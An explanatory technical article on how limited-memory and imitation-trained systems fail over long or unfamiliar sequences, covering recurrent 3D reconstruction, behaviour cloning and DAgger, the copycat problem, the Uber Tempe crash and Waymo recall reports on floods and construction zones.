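Some evidence comes from a vision model, which is closer to a self-driving car's system than a language model is. CUT3R is a recurrent model that estimates depth and the camera's position from video. Its developers trained it mostly on 64-frame sequences, and it gets worse on longer ones. *SSR* (2026) reports that on KITTI, a set of recordings from a moving car, CUT3R's depth estimates became clearly less accurate as sequences grew beyond the usual test length of 110 frames. The paper attributes this to forgetting and reports that feeding earlier context back into the model helped.

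In *TTT3R*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) also mainly blame forgetting. CUT3R's update gives every new frame full weight, even a blurred or featureless one, and so overwrites older information. Their method, TTT3R, gives less weight to frames that match the state poorly. They also tried resetting the state every 100 frames and joining the resulting pieces using the estimated camera positions.

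| Method | Camera position error, 1,000 frames | Relative depth error on KITTI, 500 frames |
|---|---|---|
| CUT3R | 0.173 | 15.2% |
| CUT3R with resets | 0.126 | 12.8% |
| TTT3R | 0.106 | 13.1% |
| TTT3R with resets | 0.093 | 11.5% |

Resets help even though they discard more history, which suggests that forgetting was not the only problem and that the state itself had become harmful after a few hundred frames, either because it was unfamiliar or because errors had built up in it. TTT3R's benefit suggests that CUT3R was also losing useful information. Chen and colleagues report that their own method still fails beyond 1,000 frames without resets, which they describe as consistent with the unexplored states hypothesis.

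### When the system loses its state

Losing state too early is the opposite problem, and it matters in object tracking. A simple tracker repeats three steps with every new frame. Suppose a pedestrian is 6 m to the left of a car's path and walking towards it at 1.5 m/s, and a new frame arrives every 0.2 seconds.

1. **Predict.** The tracker uses the stored position and speed to compute where the pedestrian should be now: 6 − 1.5 × 0.2 = 5.7 m from the path.
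2. **Match.** The new frame contains objects at 5.6 m and 14 m. The tracker assigns the one at 5.6 m to the pedestrian, because it is closer to the prediction.
3. **Update.** The tracker moves its estimate halfway from the predicted position to the observed one, to 5.65 m. The pedestrian has come 0.1 m further than predicted in 0.2 seconds, a discrepancy of 0.5 m/s. The tracker adds a tenth of this to the speed, which becomes 1.55 m/s.

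At that speed, the pedestrian will reach the car's path in about 3.6 seconds. If the tracker now discards its state, it has only one position and cannot compute a speed from it. If it assumes a speed of zero, it predicts that the pedestrian will stay 5.65 m away, even though the sensors still detect her in every frame. A second frame gives only a rough speed, since an error of 10 cm in each position can throw the estimate off by 1 m/s.

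A failure of this kind contributed to a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing in automated mode hit a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the software in detail.

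The system predicted an object's path from its tracking history and from a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, that goal was usually to continue along the lane. Whenever the system changed an object's classification, it stopped using that object's tracking history. It assigned no goal to objects classified as "other" and treated them as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
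|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

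The SUV was travelling at about 44 mph, so it covered roughly 110 m between first detecting the woman and hitting her. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, it could no longer do so and detected an emergency. Uber had designed it to delay braking for one second in emergencies, to avoid reacting to false alarms. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The SUV hit her at 39 mph.

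Discarded history was only part of the prediction failure. When the classification stayed the same for long enough, the system used the history but still predicted travel along the left lane, because that was the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles. It could have predicted a crossing from the woman's observed movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian. It never classified her that way, and its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

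The system was brittle because each change in an object's label removed the whole tracking history from the next prediction, and a small change in a classifier's scores can be enough to change the label. A person pushing a bicycle could plausibly receive several labels, so difficulty recognising her also made her movement harder to predict.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes and to treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal. In Uber's simulation, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash. The simulation does not show how much the preserved history contributed, because Uber had changed several things at once and the new software also classified the woman correctly from 88 m away.

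The NTSB named the human operator's failure to monitor the road while distracted by her phone, rather than the software, as the probable cause. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators, and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk.

### Choosing how long the memory should be

Keeping history for longer would have been better in Tempe, but it can also do harm. If a tracker mistakenly matches a moving cyclist's track to a parked car, it should reset, because the old speed would make it predict that the car will move.

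Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, found that out-of-distribution situations could contaminate the running state of game-playing agents and disturb their decisions long afterward. The agents' estimates of how well they were doing depended on old observations even in versions of the games where the current screen showed everything they needed. A longer memory gives irrelevant history more opportunity to cause harm, and it can also provide shortcuts.

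The trade-off is easy to calculate for the one-number state. Multiplying the state by 1 minus the multiplier gives a weighted average of recent observations. The table compares two multipliers, assuming that random errors in the observations are independent.

| | Multiplier 0.9 | Multiplier 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Random error in the average, compared with a single observation | 23% | 7% |
| Steps to absorb 90% of a lasting change | 22 | 230 |
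| Steps until a faulty reading has 1% of its original effect | 44 | 459 |
| Share of the final state reached in 50 steps of training | 99.5% | 39.5% |

The longer memory filters out random errors better, but it responds to real changes about ten times more slowly and needs longer training streams to cover its range of states. Forecasters with long windows have the same lag. Which multiplier is better depends on how noisy the observations are and how often conditions change. If either differs from what the engineers expected, a memory length that worked well in testing may no longer be suitable.

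Engineers can let training choose how much of the state to keep, but the choice then depends on the training sequences. When Chen and colleagues added learned controls of this kind to CUT3R and trained them on sequences of up to 64 frames, the best version reduced the camera position error only from 0.173 to 0.154. Longer training sequences gave better results, but their hardware could not handle more than that. A fixed schedule also needs tuning. Resetting the state every 100 frames worked better than every 50 or every 150. Updating it only once every 100 frames lowered the position error to 0.144 but made the camera's rotation error about six times as large.

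A system can also use separate memories for different jobs. *Mem3R* (2026) builds on CUT3R, tracking the camera with one memory and storing the scene's geometry in another, which makes its results more consistent over long sequences. *Rethinking the State Update Gate for Long-Sequence Recurrent 3D Reconstruction* (2026) calls it an open question how to update a fixed-size state over a long stream.

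## Errors that feed back through a system's own actions and history

A wrong steering command moves the car, so every later frame shows the road from a different place. The next observation x_{t+1} then depends on the output y_t as well as on the outside world, and the system's own errors can take it outside its training conditions even when the road, weather and traffic are all familiar. A wrong depth estimate from CUT3R does not affect the next frame, because it does not move the camera. Other limited-memory systems also have feedback loops. A bank never finds out whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent, and a forecaster may use its prediction for the next hour as an input when it predicts the hour after that.

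Developers often train driving and robot systems by behaviour cloning. A skilled person, called the expert, does the task while the developers record the sensor readings and the person's actions. A model then learns to predict the expert's action from the sensor readings, and the trained model is called a policy. The recordings contain only the situations that experts get into, so a driver who keeps to the middle of the lane rarely shows how to get back from its edge.

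### How one mistake leads to more

Suppose a cloned policy makes a mistake with probability 0.001 at each step while it is in familiar situations. If it is back on course one step after every mistake, the expected number of steps spent off course in a run of 100 is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

Now suppose the first mistake takes the policy into a state the demonstrations never covered, and it never recovers. Step t counts as one error if the first mistake has happened by then, which has probability 1 − 0.999^t, or roughly 0.001t. The expected total over 100 steps is about 0.001 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5.05 errors, or 4.9 without the approximation.

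| Steps | Expected cost if each mistake is isolated | Expected cost if the policy never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

Increasing the run length from 100 steps to 200 doubles the total penalty when mistakes are isolated, but almost quadruples it when the system cannot recover from a mistake. The penalty is also uneven across runs. About 90% of the 100-step runs contain no mistake and incur no penalty, while the other 10% incur about 51 each. The average penalty rises smoothly with run length, even though each failed run goes from normal to useless in one step.

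Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost of a cloned policy can grow with the square of the number of steps. If the cost of a step is never more than 1, their bound is:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J(π) is the expected total cost of the policy, J(π*) is that of the expert, T is the number of steps, and ε is the policy's average error rate in situations the expert gets into. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost is at most 10, twice the figure in the example. This limit is higher because ε is an average over the run, and the mistakes may all come early. A policy with a 10% chance of a mistake at the first step and none afterwards has the same average error rate of 0.001, and its expected cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10.

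The same growth can occur in a system that only makes predictions, if it reads its own earlier outputs. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a result by Kääriäinen about a predictor that takes its previous output as an input but was trained with that input always correct. With an error rate of 0.001, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes in 100 steps.

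### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. In its simplest form it has four steps:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the engineers train a policy on the recordings.
2. The policy does the task itself, and the engineers record the situations it gets into.
3. The expert supplies the correct action for each of those situations.
4. The engineers add these examples to all the earlier ones, train a new policy and go back to step 2.

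The training data then include the situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to. After enough rounds, one of the policies has an extra cost of at most about uTε, plus a constant. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover within three steps, u is about 3, and with T = 100 and ε = 0.001 the main term is 0.3. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than for ordinary cloning. The ε in this bound is also harder to keep small, because it covers the situations that the learned policies reach as well as the expert's.

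In one test, the policy steered a kart in a racing game, on a track it could fall off. Ordinary cloning did not improve as the human expert drove more laps, because the laps were all similar and contained no recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, the policy almost never fell after five rounds of about one lap each, and never fell after 15. In a second test, with a Super Mario game, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so the data had no examples of what to do right next to an obstacle.

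DAgger needs an expert who can label whatever situations the policy gets into, and on a public road some of these would be dangerous. Car developers can use a simulator instead, but then the situations are only as realistic as the simulator.

### When errors compound less, and when they compound more

The quadratic bound describes a worst case, and later theory shows that it does not always apply. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies cloning with the logarithmic loss, a common training objective that penalises a policy for giving low probability to the expert's action. It assumes that the model can represent the expert exactly, that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and that one policy is used at every step. Under these conditions, it bounds the chance that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in a run. If this chance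 is at most p for runs of any length, the expected cost over T steps is at most pT, which grows linearly with T.

They also proved that DAgger and similar methods cannot do better than this without further assumptions. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the cloned policy's shortfall, adjusted for run length, did not grow as runs got longer. Quadratic growth can return if the expert acts partly at random or if each step has a separate policy.

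The assumption that the model can represent the expert exactly seems to matter a great deal. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that, in its experiments, the error of cloned policies depended strongly on run length, while the error of DAgger policies depended on it less. It attributes this to the models' inability to represent the expert exactly, which would also explain why its results differ from those of Foster and colleagues. Driving data presumably have this problem too, because drivers react to things that the sensors record badly or not at all.

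Errors can compound much faster than quadratically when actions and positions vary continuously. Suppose a policy adds a steering error of 1 mm at every step, and between steps the vehicle's existing offset is multiplied by a fixed factor that depends on how the vehicle and its surroundings respond. If the factor is 0.5, the offset never exceeds 2 mm. If it is 1, the offset reaches 10 mm after ten steps. If it is 2, the offset is over a metre after ten steps.

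*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that the error from cloning in such settings can grow as 2^H over H steps. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a proof by Simchowitz et al. that changes to the learning procedure alone cannot prevent exponential growth. It therefore proposes collecting more exploratory data and using action chunking, in which the policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out before predicting again.

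*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* finds in its analysis that a policy that chooses an action at every step, but bases it on an older observation, reduces compounding errors by exactly as much as chunking does. This casts doubt on the common explanation that chunking works because the policy makes fewer decisions and so has fewer chances to go wrong.

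### Causal confusion and the copycat problem

When a policy's actions affect its later inputs, a harmless-looking cue can also cause mistakes. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two driving policies. Policy A receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Policy B receives the same image with the dashboard covered. Both predict the expert's actions well on recorded data, but only B drives well.

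In the recordings, the light is on in nearly every frame in which the expert is braking, so policy A learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only if A brakes, and A brakes only if the light is on, so A does not brake when a pedestrian steps out. De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, because the policy treats an effect of braking as its cause. It is a shortcut of the kind Geirhos and colleagues describe, but it fails without any outside change, as soon as the policy takes over from the expert.

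The same thing happened when de Haan and colleagues gave policies the previous action as an extra input in simple control tasks and Atari games. In Pong, the extra input reduced the error on held-out demonstrations but lowered scores in play. As a remedy, they trained one network that could work with any subset of its inputs, then found the right subset by letting the network act or by asking an expert about situations in which different subsets led to different actions. This took far fewer questions to the expert than DAgger.

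A window of recent frames provides a similar cue, since two consecutive frames often reveal what the driver just did. A policy can then learn to repeat that action, which Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. Suppose a recording of 100 steps shows a car waiting at a red light for 60 steps and then driving off. A policy that always repeats the expert's last action gets 99 of the 100 steps right, missing only the one when the light turns green. When this policy controls the car, its own last action is always "brake", so the car never moves.

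The researchers expect the problem when successive actions are strongly correlated and the history reveals past actions, both of which are normal in driving. To test this, they trained policies on pairs of observations in six simulated tasks, such as walking and running. They then used a second model to predict each policy's next action from its previous nine actions. In all six tasks, the cloned policy was more predictable than the expert. Policies that were more predictable relative to the expert tended to perform worse, and some simulated runners never started to move.

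Wen and colleagues improved performance by training the policy against a second network, which is trained to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features. The policy learns to discard information about the previous action that it does not need for predicting the next one. Discarding all of it would hurt performance, because at most steps the previous action predicts the next one well.

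### Why open-loop scores mislead

Open-loop testing scores a policy's outputs on recorded data, while in closed-loop testing the outputs determine the policy's next inputs. An open-loop test cannot reveal a copycat, because the recorded history always contains the expert's correct actions. De Haan and colleagues reproduce an example from a driving experiment by Wang et al. (not the group behind POPGym Arcade). Two policies with the same architecture drove a car in the game GTA V, but only one received the car's past positions.

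| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out demonstrations | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

Lower perplexity is better, so a developer who had only the first row would choose the policy with history. But that policy drove a 46% shorter distance. It also had worse intervention and collision counts, though these are weaker evidence than the distance because they vary a lot between runs.

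Miller and colleagues found that held-out accuracy was usually a good guide to accuracy on new photographs, but in that setting a classifier's mistake on one photograph did not affect the next. In driving, a few decisions, such as when to start braking, determine what happens at all the other steps, yet an open-loop score gives every recorded step similar weight. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, states that low imitation error does not guarantee success in closed loop, which depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states met in use.

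Even a closed-loop test can miss a copycat if continuing as before usually leads to the right place. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) addresses this with a benchmark for driving planners. The benchmark starts from 3,888 recorded scenarios in the Waymo Open Dataset. It keeps the one-second history of each scenario but adds other destinations that the car could reach by going straight, turning or changing lanes, which gives 9,096 scenarios. A planner succeeds if it gets within 2 metres of the destination.

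The researchers tested MTR, a leading model for predicting the paths of road users, as a planner. It reached the destination 51.0% of the time on the original scenarios and 20.6% on the enlarged set. Part of this drop occurs because MTR isn't given the destination. It proposes six paths and follows the one it rates most likely. When the researchers instead picked the path that ended nearest the destination, success on the enlarged set was 30.8%.

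Adding reinforcement learning, in which the planner learns by trial and error in the simulator, raised success to 49.6%. The combined planner hardly ever got stuck, but increases in collisions (from 15.6% to 22.3%) and departures from the road (from 8.9% to 26.8%) offset much of that gain. The combined planner also received the destination as an input, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

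The results for the original scenarios depend heavily on the details of the loop. In the table, a simple driver model controls the other cars.

| What controls the car | Reached destination | Collided | Left the road | Got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the recorded human drive | 82.3% | 17.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| MTR, one prediction followed to the end | 37.9% | 21.6% | 18.0% | 22.5% |
| MTR, new prediction at every step | 15.4% | 16.3% | 16.0% | 53% |
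| The same, with a controller that smooths the path | 51.3% | 12.4% | 4.2% | 32.1% |

Without the controller, making a new prediction at every step more than halved the planner's success rate, even though it should help the planner correct itself. Zhou and colleagues found that MTR's predicted position for the next tenth of a second was unstable, and in this set-up each such error becomes part of the next input. The controller instead works out feasible actions for one second ahead.

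The first row shows the human drives crashing in one case out of six, but the real drivers did not crash that often. When the other cars also replayed their recorded movements, the human drives reached the destination 99.8% of the time. Some of the planner's collisions may therefore come from simulated traffic that does not behave as real traffic did.

### Too few histories to learn from

Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *BPP* that the main obstacle to training a policy to use the useful information in its history is poor coverage of the possible histories. If an attempt to grasp something can go three ways at each of ten points, there are 3^10 = 59,049 possible histories, and skilled demonstrators produce very few of them.

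In one simulated task, a robot arm enters a fixed seven-digit password on buttons whose positions change every time. The policy controlling the arm must track how many buttons it has pressed, which the current image does not show. The researchers trained a small classifier to predict this number from the policy's internal features. The classifier did well on expert runs. On the policy's own runs, its error was 7.2 times as large as on expert runs if the policy had learned to predict chunks of 10 actions, and 2.9 times as large with chunks of 50.

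Long chunks thus prevented collapse but did not remove the problem. A policy trained on chunks of 50 actions still did much better than one trained on chunks of 10 when it carried out only 10 actions before predicting again, so the benefit did not come only from making fewer decisions. Repeating the last action predicts the next 50 poorly, so training on long chunks may discourage the copycat shortcut.

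The researchers then tried to teach the policy directly what it needed to remember. They added an auxiliary loss, an extra term in the training objective, that rewarded its image encoder for predicting the correct number of buttons pressed. The predictions improved on new expert runs, but on the policy's own runs their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 55.5% to 19.0%. The extra term had apparently strengthened the policy's reliance on cues that held only in expert histories, and it could not supply examples of histories with mistakes.

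Their remedy, Big Picture Policies, changes the policy's input instead. About once a second, a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, checks whether a particular event, such as a button press or a drawer opening, has just happened. The policy receives the current image and one key frame for each event. A run with three failed grasps before a success then gives nearly the same input as a run that succeeds at once, so the training data cover far more of the inputs the policy will get.

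On four tasks with a real two-armed robot, policies that saw only the current image succeeded 14.4% of the time on average, and policies with ordinary history succeeded 12.8% of the time. Requiring the policies with history to predict past actions as well raised their success rate to 31.8%, and policies that used key frames reached 53.6%. In one task, moving two handfuls of marshmallows into a bowl, a policy with ordinary history sometimes made the dropping movement with an empty gripper, replaying the order of events in the demonstrations regardless of what the cameras showed.

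Key frames require someone to decide in advance which events matter, and the vision-language model takes three to five seconds to answer and sometimes reports an event that did not happen. More data can also be an alternative to key frames. In a mug-swapping task, extra demonstrations at first made the policy with ordinary history worse, but with enough of them it matched the one with key frames, as would be expected if the problem was a lack of coverage.

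Policies that rely on longer histories may need more training data than anyone can collect. In *Workspace Models*, Dashora, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained policies on a simple navigation task in which the goal appeared only once. Success rates fell as the required history grew, and appeared to level off even when they added demonstrations. On robot tasks, policies given every past frame had a success rate of zero. Their method uses vision-language models only during training, to teach a small encoder what to keep in a compact summary. This did better than selecting key frames during use, and avoided the delay that selection adds.

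### When to forget

A policy could also keep its ordinary history and discard it when it becomes harmful. *MOON* (2026) examines this in simulated buildings, where an agent follows written directions using camera images. The researchers counted an agent as having deviated when it was more than 2 metres from the described route. They ran each of four existing policies twice from the same position, once with its history and once with the history cleared, leaving only the directions and the current image.

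Clearing the history at the onset of a deviation raised the success rate from 13.7% to 28.6% over 915 cases. Clearing it when the policy was on route lowered the success rate from 76.0% to 48.3% over 1,465 cases. Both effects appeared in all four policies. Because the history helps on route, permanently shortening the window would not be a good solution.

One possible explanation is that images from the wrong part of the building mislead the policy. To test this, the researchers altered the history in 779 cases, each at least ten steps after a deviation began. With the history cleared, the policies succeeded in 26.3% of these cases.

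| History given to the policy | Success compared with clearing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Full history | −13.2 |
| Only the part up to the onset of the deviation | −10.0 |
| Full history in shuffled order | −13.0 |
| History of the same length from another building | −12.5 |
| Copies of the current image | −8.7 |
| Random noise | −7.7 |

Removing the off-route images recovered only about a quarter of the loss, so those images are not the main cause. Even noise did more than half as much harm as the real history. The harm was 3.5 points when the policy kept only its last two steps, and it grew with longer histories. The researchers suggest that the policies react more to the presence and length of a history than to its content. In training, every history came from an expert, so having a history coincided with being on course.

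The effect was that the policies turned too rarely. Just after a deviation began, when the last step had been forward, an expert in the same position would have continued without turning in 2% of cases. The policies did so in 48% of cases with their history and in 11% without it. The paper calls this behavioural inertia and compares it with a problem Codevilla et al. described in driving, where a policy that received the car's own speed learned that a stopped car tends to stay stopped. These harmful histories result from the policy's own mistake, whereas the unexplored states of Buitrago Ruiz and Gu arise simply because a stream goes on for too long.

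In use, the agent has no access to the correct route, so it needs a way to detect when to clear its memory. The researchers trained a deviation judge, an add-on to the policy's own network, which takes as input the directions, a sample of past images, the recent actions and the policy's proposed next actions. Its training examples came from the policy's own runs. The researchers labeled an example "lost" if the agent was off route and was still off route at half or more of a set of later steps, which excludes brief detours.

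The judge's score is the logarithm of the odds that the agent is lost, averaged over recent decisions. To set the alarm threshold, the researchers recorded the highest score in each held-out run that the policy had completed successfully. With 99 such runs and a target of 10% false alarms, the threshold would be the 90th score in ascending order. A new successful run then has at most a 10% chance of setting off the alarm, if it comes from the same distribution as the held-out runs. In test buildings absent from training, the false alarm rate was 13.0%.

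When the alarm goes off, the system clears the history and switches to a second policy, which the researchers trained by trial and error to recover from such positions. They applied this method to a fifth policy, which on its own reached its destination in 63.8% of runs.

| What triggers clearing | Clearing only | Clearing and recovery policy |
|---|---|---|
| Random alarms, as many as the judge gives | 58.2% | 60.4% |
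| Deviation judge | 65.6% | 69.0% |
| True distance from the route | 69.0% | 71.2% |

Clearing at random times did more harm than good, so the timing matters. The judge raised an alarm in only 56.3% of the runs that the original policy failed, typically 13 steps after the deviation had begun. The full system turned 24.6% of the failures into successes and 5.8% of the successes into failures. These gains may be slightly overstated because the researchers chose the false-alarm target by comparing success rates on the test runs.

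Sobol Mark and colleagues used robot arms, and *MOON* simulated navigation in steps of 25 cm, where an agent can lose its way for 13 steps without hurting anyone. Neither tested road vehicles. A car that cleared its whole history would also lose the speeds of the vehicles and pedestrians around it, as Uber's software did in Tempe whenever it reclassified an object. A driving system might clear the record of its own path and keep its tracks of other road users, but neither paper tests this.

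## Self-driving cars in unfamiliar road scenes

Driverless taxis provide evidence from public roads, where mistakes can hurt people. Most of it concerns Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding 2 million a week, according to figures from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reported in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). A self-driving car processes a scene in several stages, and an unfamiliar scene can cause any of them to fail.

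### From the sensors to the driving decision

Consider a car driving at 40 mph in heavy rain towards a flooded stretch of road.

1. Cameras, radar and lidar record the scene. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return, which gives the distance to each point they hit. Still water reflects much of a shallow pulse away from the car, so the lidar may get few points from the flooded stretch, and the cameras may show a reflection of the sky.
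2. A detector, which is a trained network, turns these data into a list of objects and surfaces. It may miss the water or label it as wet road.
3. A tracker adds the detections to the running state. If spray hides the water for a few frames, the tracker may drop it.
4. A predictor estimates where other road users will go. If it expects the vehicle behind to brake late, the estimated risk of stopping goes up.
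5. A planner chooses a path and a speed. It may receive a correct report of deep water and still choose to drive on.

Some systems merge several of these stages into one network. An outside observer may not be able to tell a miss at stage 2 from a bad choice at stage 5, since the car drives into the water either way. But the two failures need different repairs, because more training pictures of floods would help with the miss and might do nothing for the bad choice.

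### Fog, rain and failed sensors

Weather can degrade the data before the detector receives them. Meteorologists define visibility roughly as the distance V over which fog reduces a beam of light to 5% of its strength. A lidar pulse has to reach an object at distance R and come back, so the share of the clear-air signal that returns is about:

0.05^(2R/V)

For a pedestrian 50 m away, this gives:

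| Visibility | Share of clear-air signal returned |
|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 74% |
| 500 m | 55% |
| 200 m | 22% |
| 100 m | 5% |
| 50 m | 0.25% |

If the lidar needs 4% of the clear-air signal to detect her, it detects her when visibility is 100 m but not at 90 m, where only 3.6% returns. She disappears from the data almost at once, even though the signal weakens smoothly. Objects that are nearer, farther away or more reflective disappear at other visibilities, so the share of all objects detected falls gradually. The formula leaves out the light that droplets scatter straight back, which adds false points close to the car.

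Adding a second kind of sensor helps less in fog than in clear air. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 5% of pedestrians on a clear day, and the car needs only one of them to detect a pedestrian. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same pedestrian 0.25% of the time. If fog raises each sensor's miss rate to 40%, both miss 16% of the time. Each sensor's miss rate has risen eightfold, while the pair's has risen 64-fold. The pair's real miss rate in fog would probably be higher still, because the same patch of fog affects both sensors. Radar works much better in fog, but it gives a coarser picture of the scene.

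A failed sensor causes a different problem for a network trained to combine camera and lidar data. If the lidar stops sending points, the network receives a combination of inputs that was not in its training data, unless the developers included examples with a sensor left out. Dirt and raindrops on a lens are partial failures of the same kind. Lohn's results with patched photographs suggest that scattered drops could be worse than a single blocked area.

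### Objects without a class

Detectors usually sort objects into a fixed list of classes. A common way to turn a network's scores into probabilities is to raise e to the power of each score and divide each result by their sum. If a mattress on the road gets scores of 2 for vehicle, 0.5 for pedestrian and 0.1 for cyclist, the probabilities are 73%, 16% and 11%. Because the probabilities must add up to 100%, the detector labels the mattress a vehicle with fairly high confidence. Developers can add a background class, but the detector may then classify the mattress as background, and the planner will receive no information about it.

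Lidar can show that something occupies a space even if the detector cannot classify it. Developers must then decide whether the car should brake for unclassified points. If it always does, it will also brake for spray and exhaust fumes.

Thin obstacles may produce few or no lidar points. If a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart, they are about 10 cm apart at 30 m, and a chain across a driveway can fall between them. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, Waymo recalled software it had used before November 2024 after its cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers. Nobody was injured. The report's entry for the cause is only "NR", so it is unclear whether the cars missed the barriers or detected and misjudged them.

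### What the recall reports establish

Manufacturers write these recall reports and NHTSA publishes them, so they give the company's own account. Three later reports cover how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025), on flooded roads (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026) and in freeway construction zones (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

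| Recall | Waymo's decision | Vehicles | Behaviour | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 2 December 2025 | 3,067 | Moved off while the bus still had its lights flashing or stop arm out | A new prediction method triggered a rule against blocking buses |
| Floods | 24 April 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for a flooded lane but did not stop | None |
| Construction zones | 8 June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove into closed zones at speed | Avoiding other hazards came first, the software did not recognise the zone, or both |

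The cause field is blank in all three reports. The explanations in the table come from the descriptions of what the cars did, and none of them mentions missing training data. The filings don't establish whether missing data caused the problems with floods, though it is a natural guess because deep water on a fast road is rare. In the school-bus case, the filings suggest a different cause.

### Water that the car had detected

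On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to the recall report, it detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo recalls its fleet of robotaxis* reports that the water swept the car into a creek in San Antonio, Texas. The car therefore detected the hazard at least partly but failed to respond safely.

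The report does not describe how the planner weighed the risk, but a simple rule shows how this can happen. Suppose a planner multiplies the car's speed by the probability that the road ahead is passable. At 40 mph and a probability of 40%, the car slows to 16 mph and drives in. Slowing down makes sense for puddles, which a slower car can cross safely, but in deep water it only delays the same outcome, so the planner needs a level of risk above which it stops.

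Waymo responded on the same day by keeping its cars off fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. It was still developing a final remedy when it submitted the report. The Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid flooded roads* dates the report to 30 April, while NHTSA's acknowledgement (2026) gives 1 May. The restriction was apparently not enough. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May, when its cars were entering flooded streets.

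### Closed freeway lanes

In one incident on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April, Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The report says these cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

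In June, Waymo installed software that was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. All its driverless cars had the update by 29 June. Eight more incidents in closed lanes followed between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

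Three Waymo cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo stopped freeway rides in other states too. On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall over closed lanes but had not yet finished a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

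A closure can consist of signs, cones, parked trucks or moving police cars, in many arrangements. The failures may have recurred because the June update covered the arrangements seen in spring but not enough of the others. The public documents do not establish this, and the update may have prevented many incidents that nobody counted.

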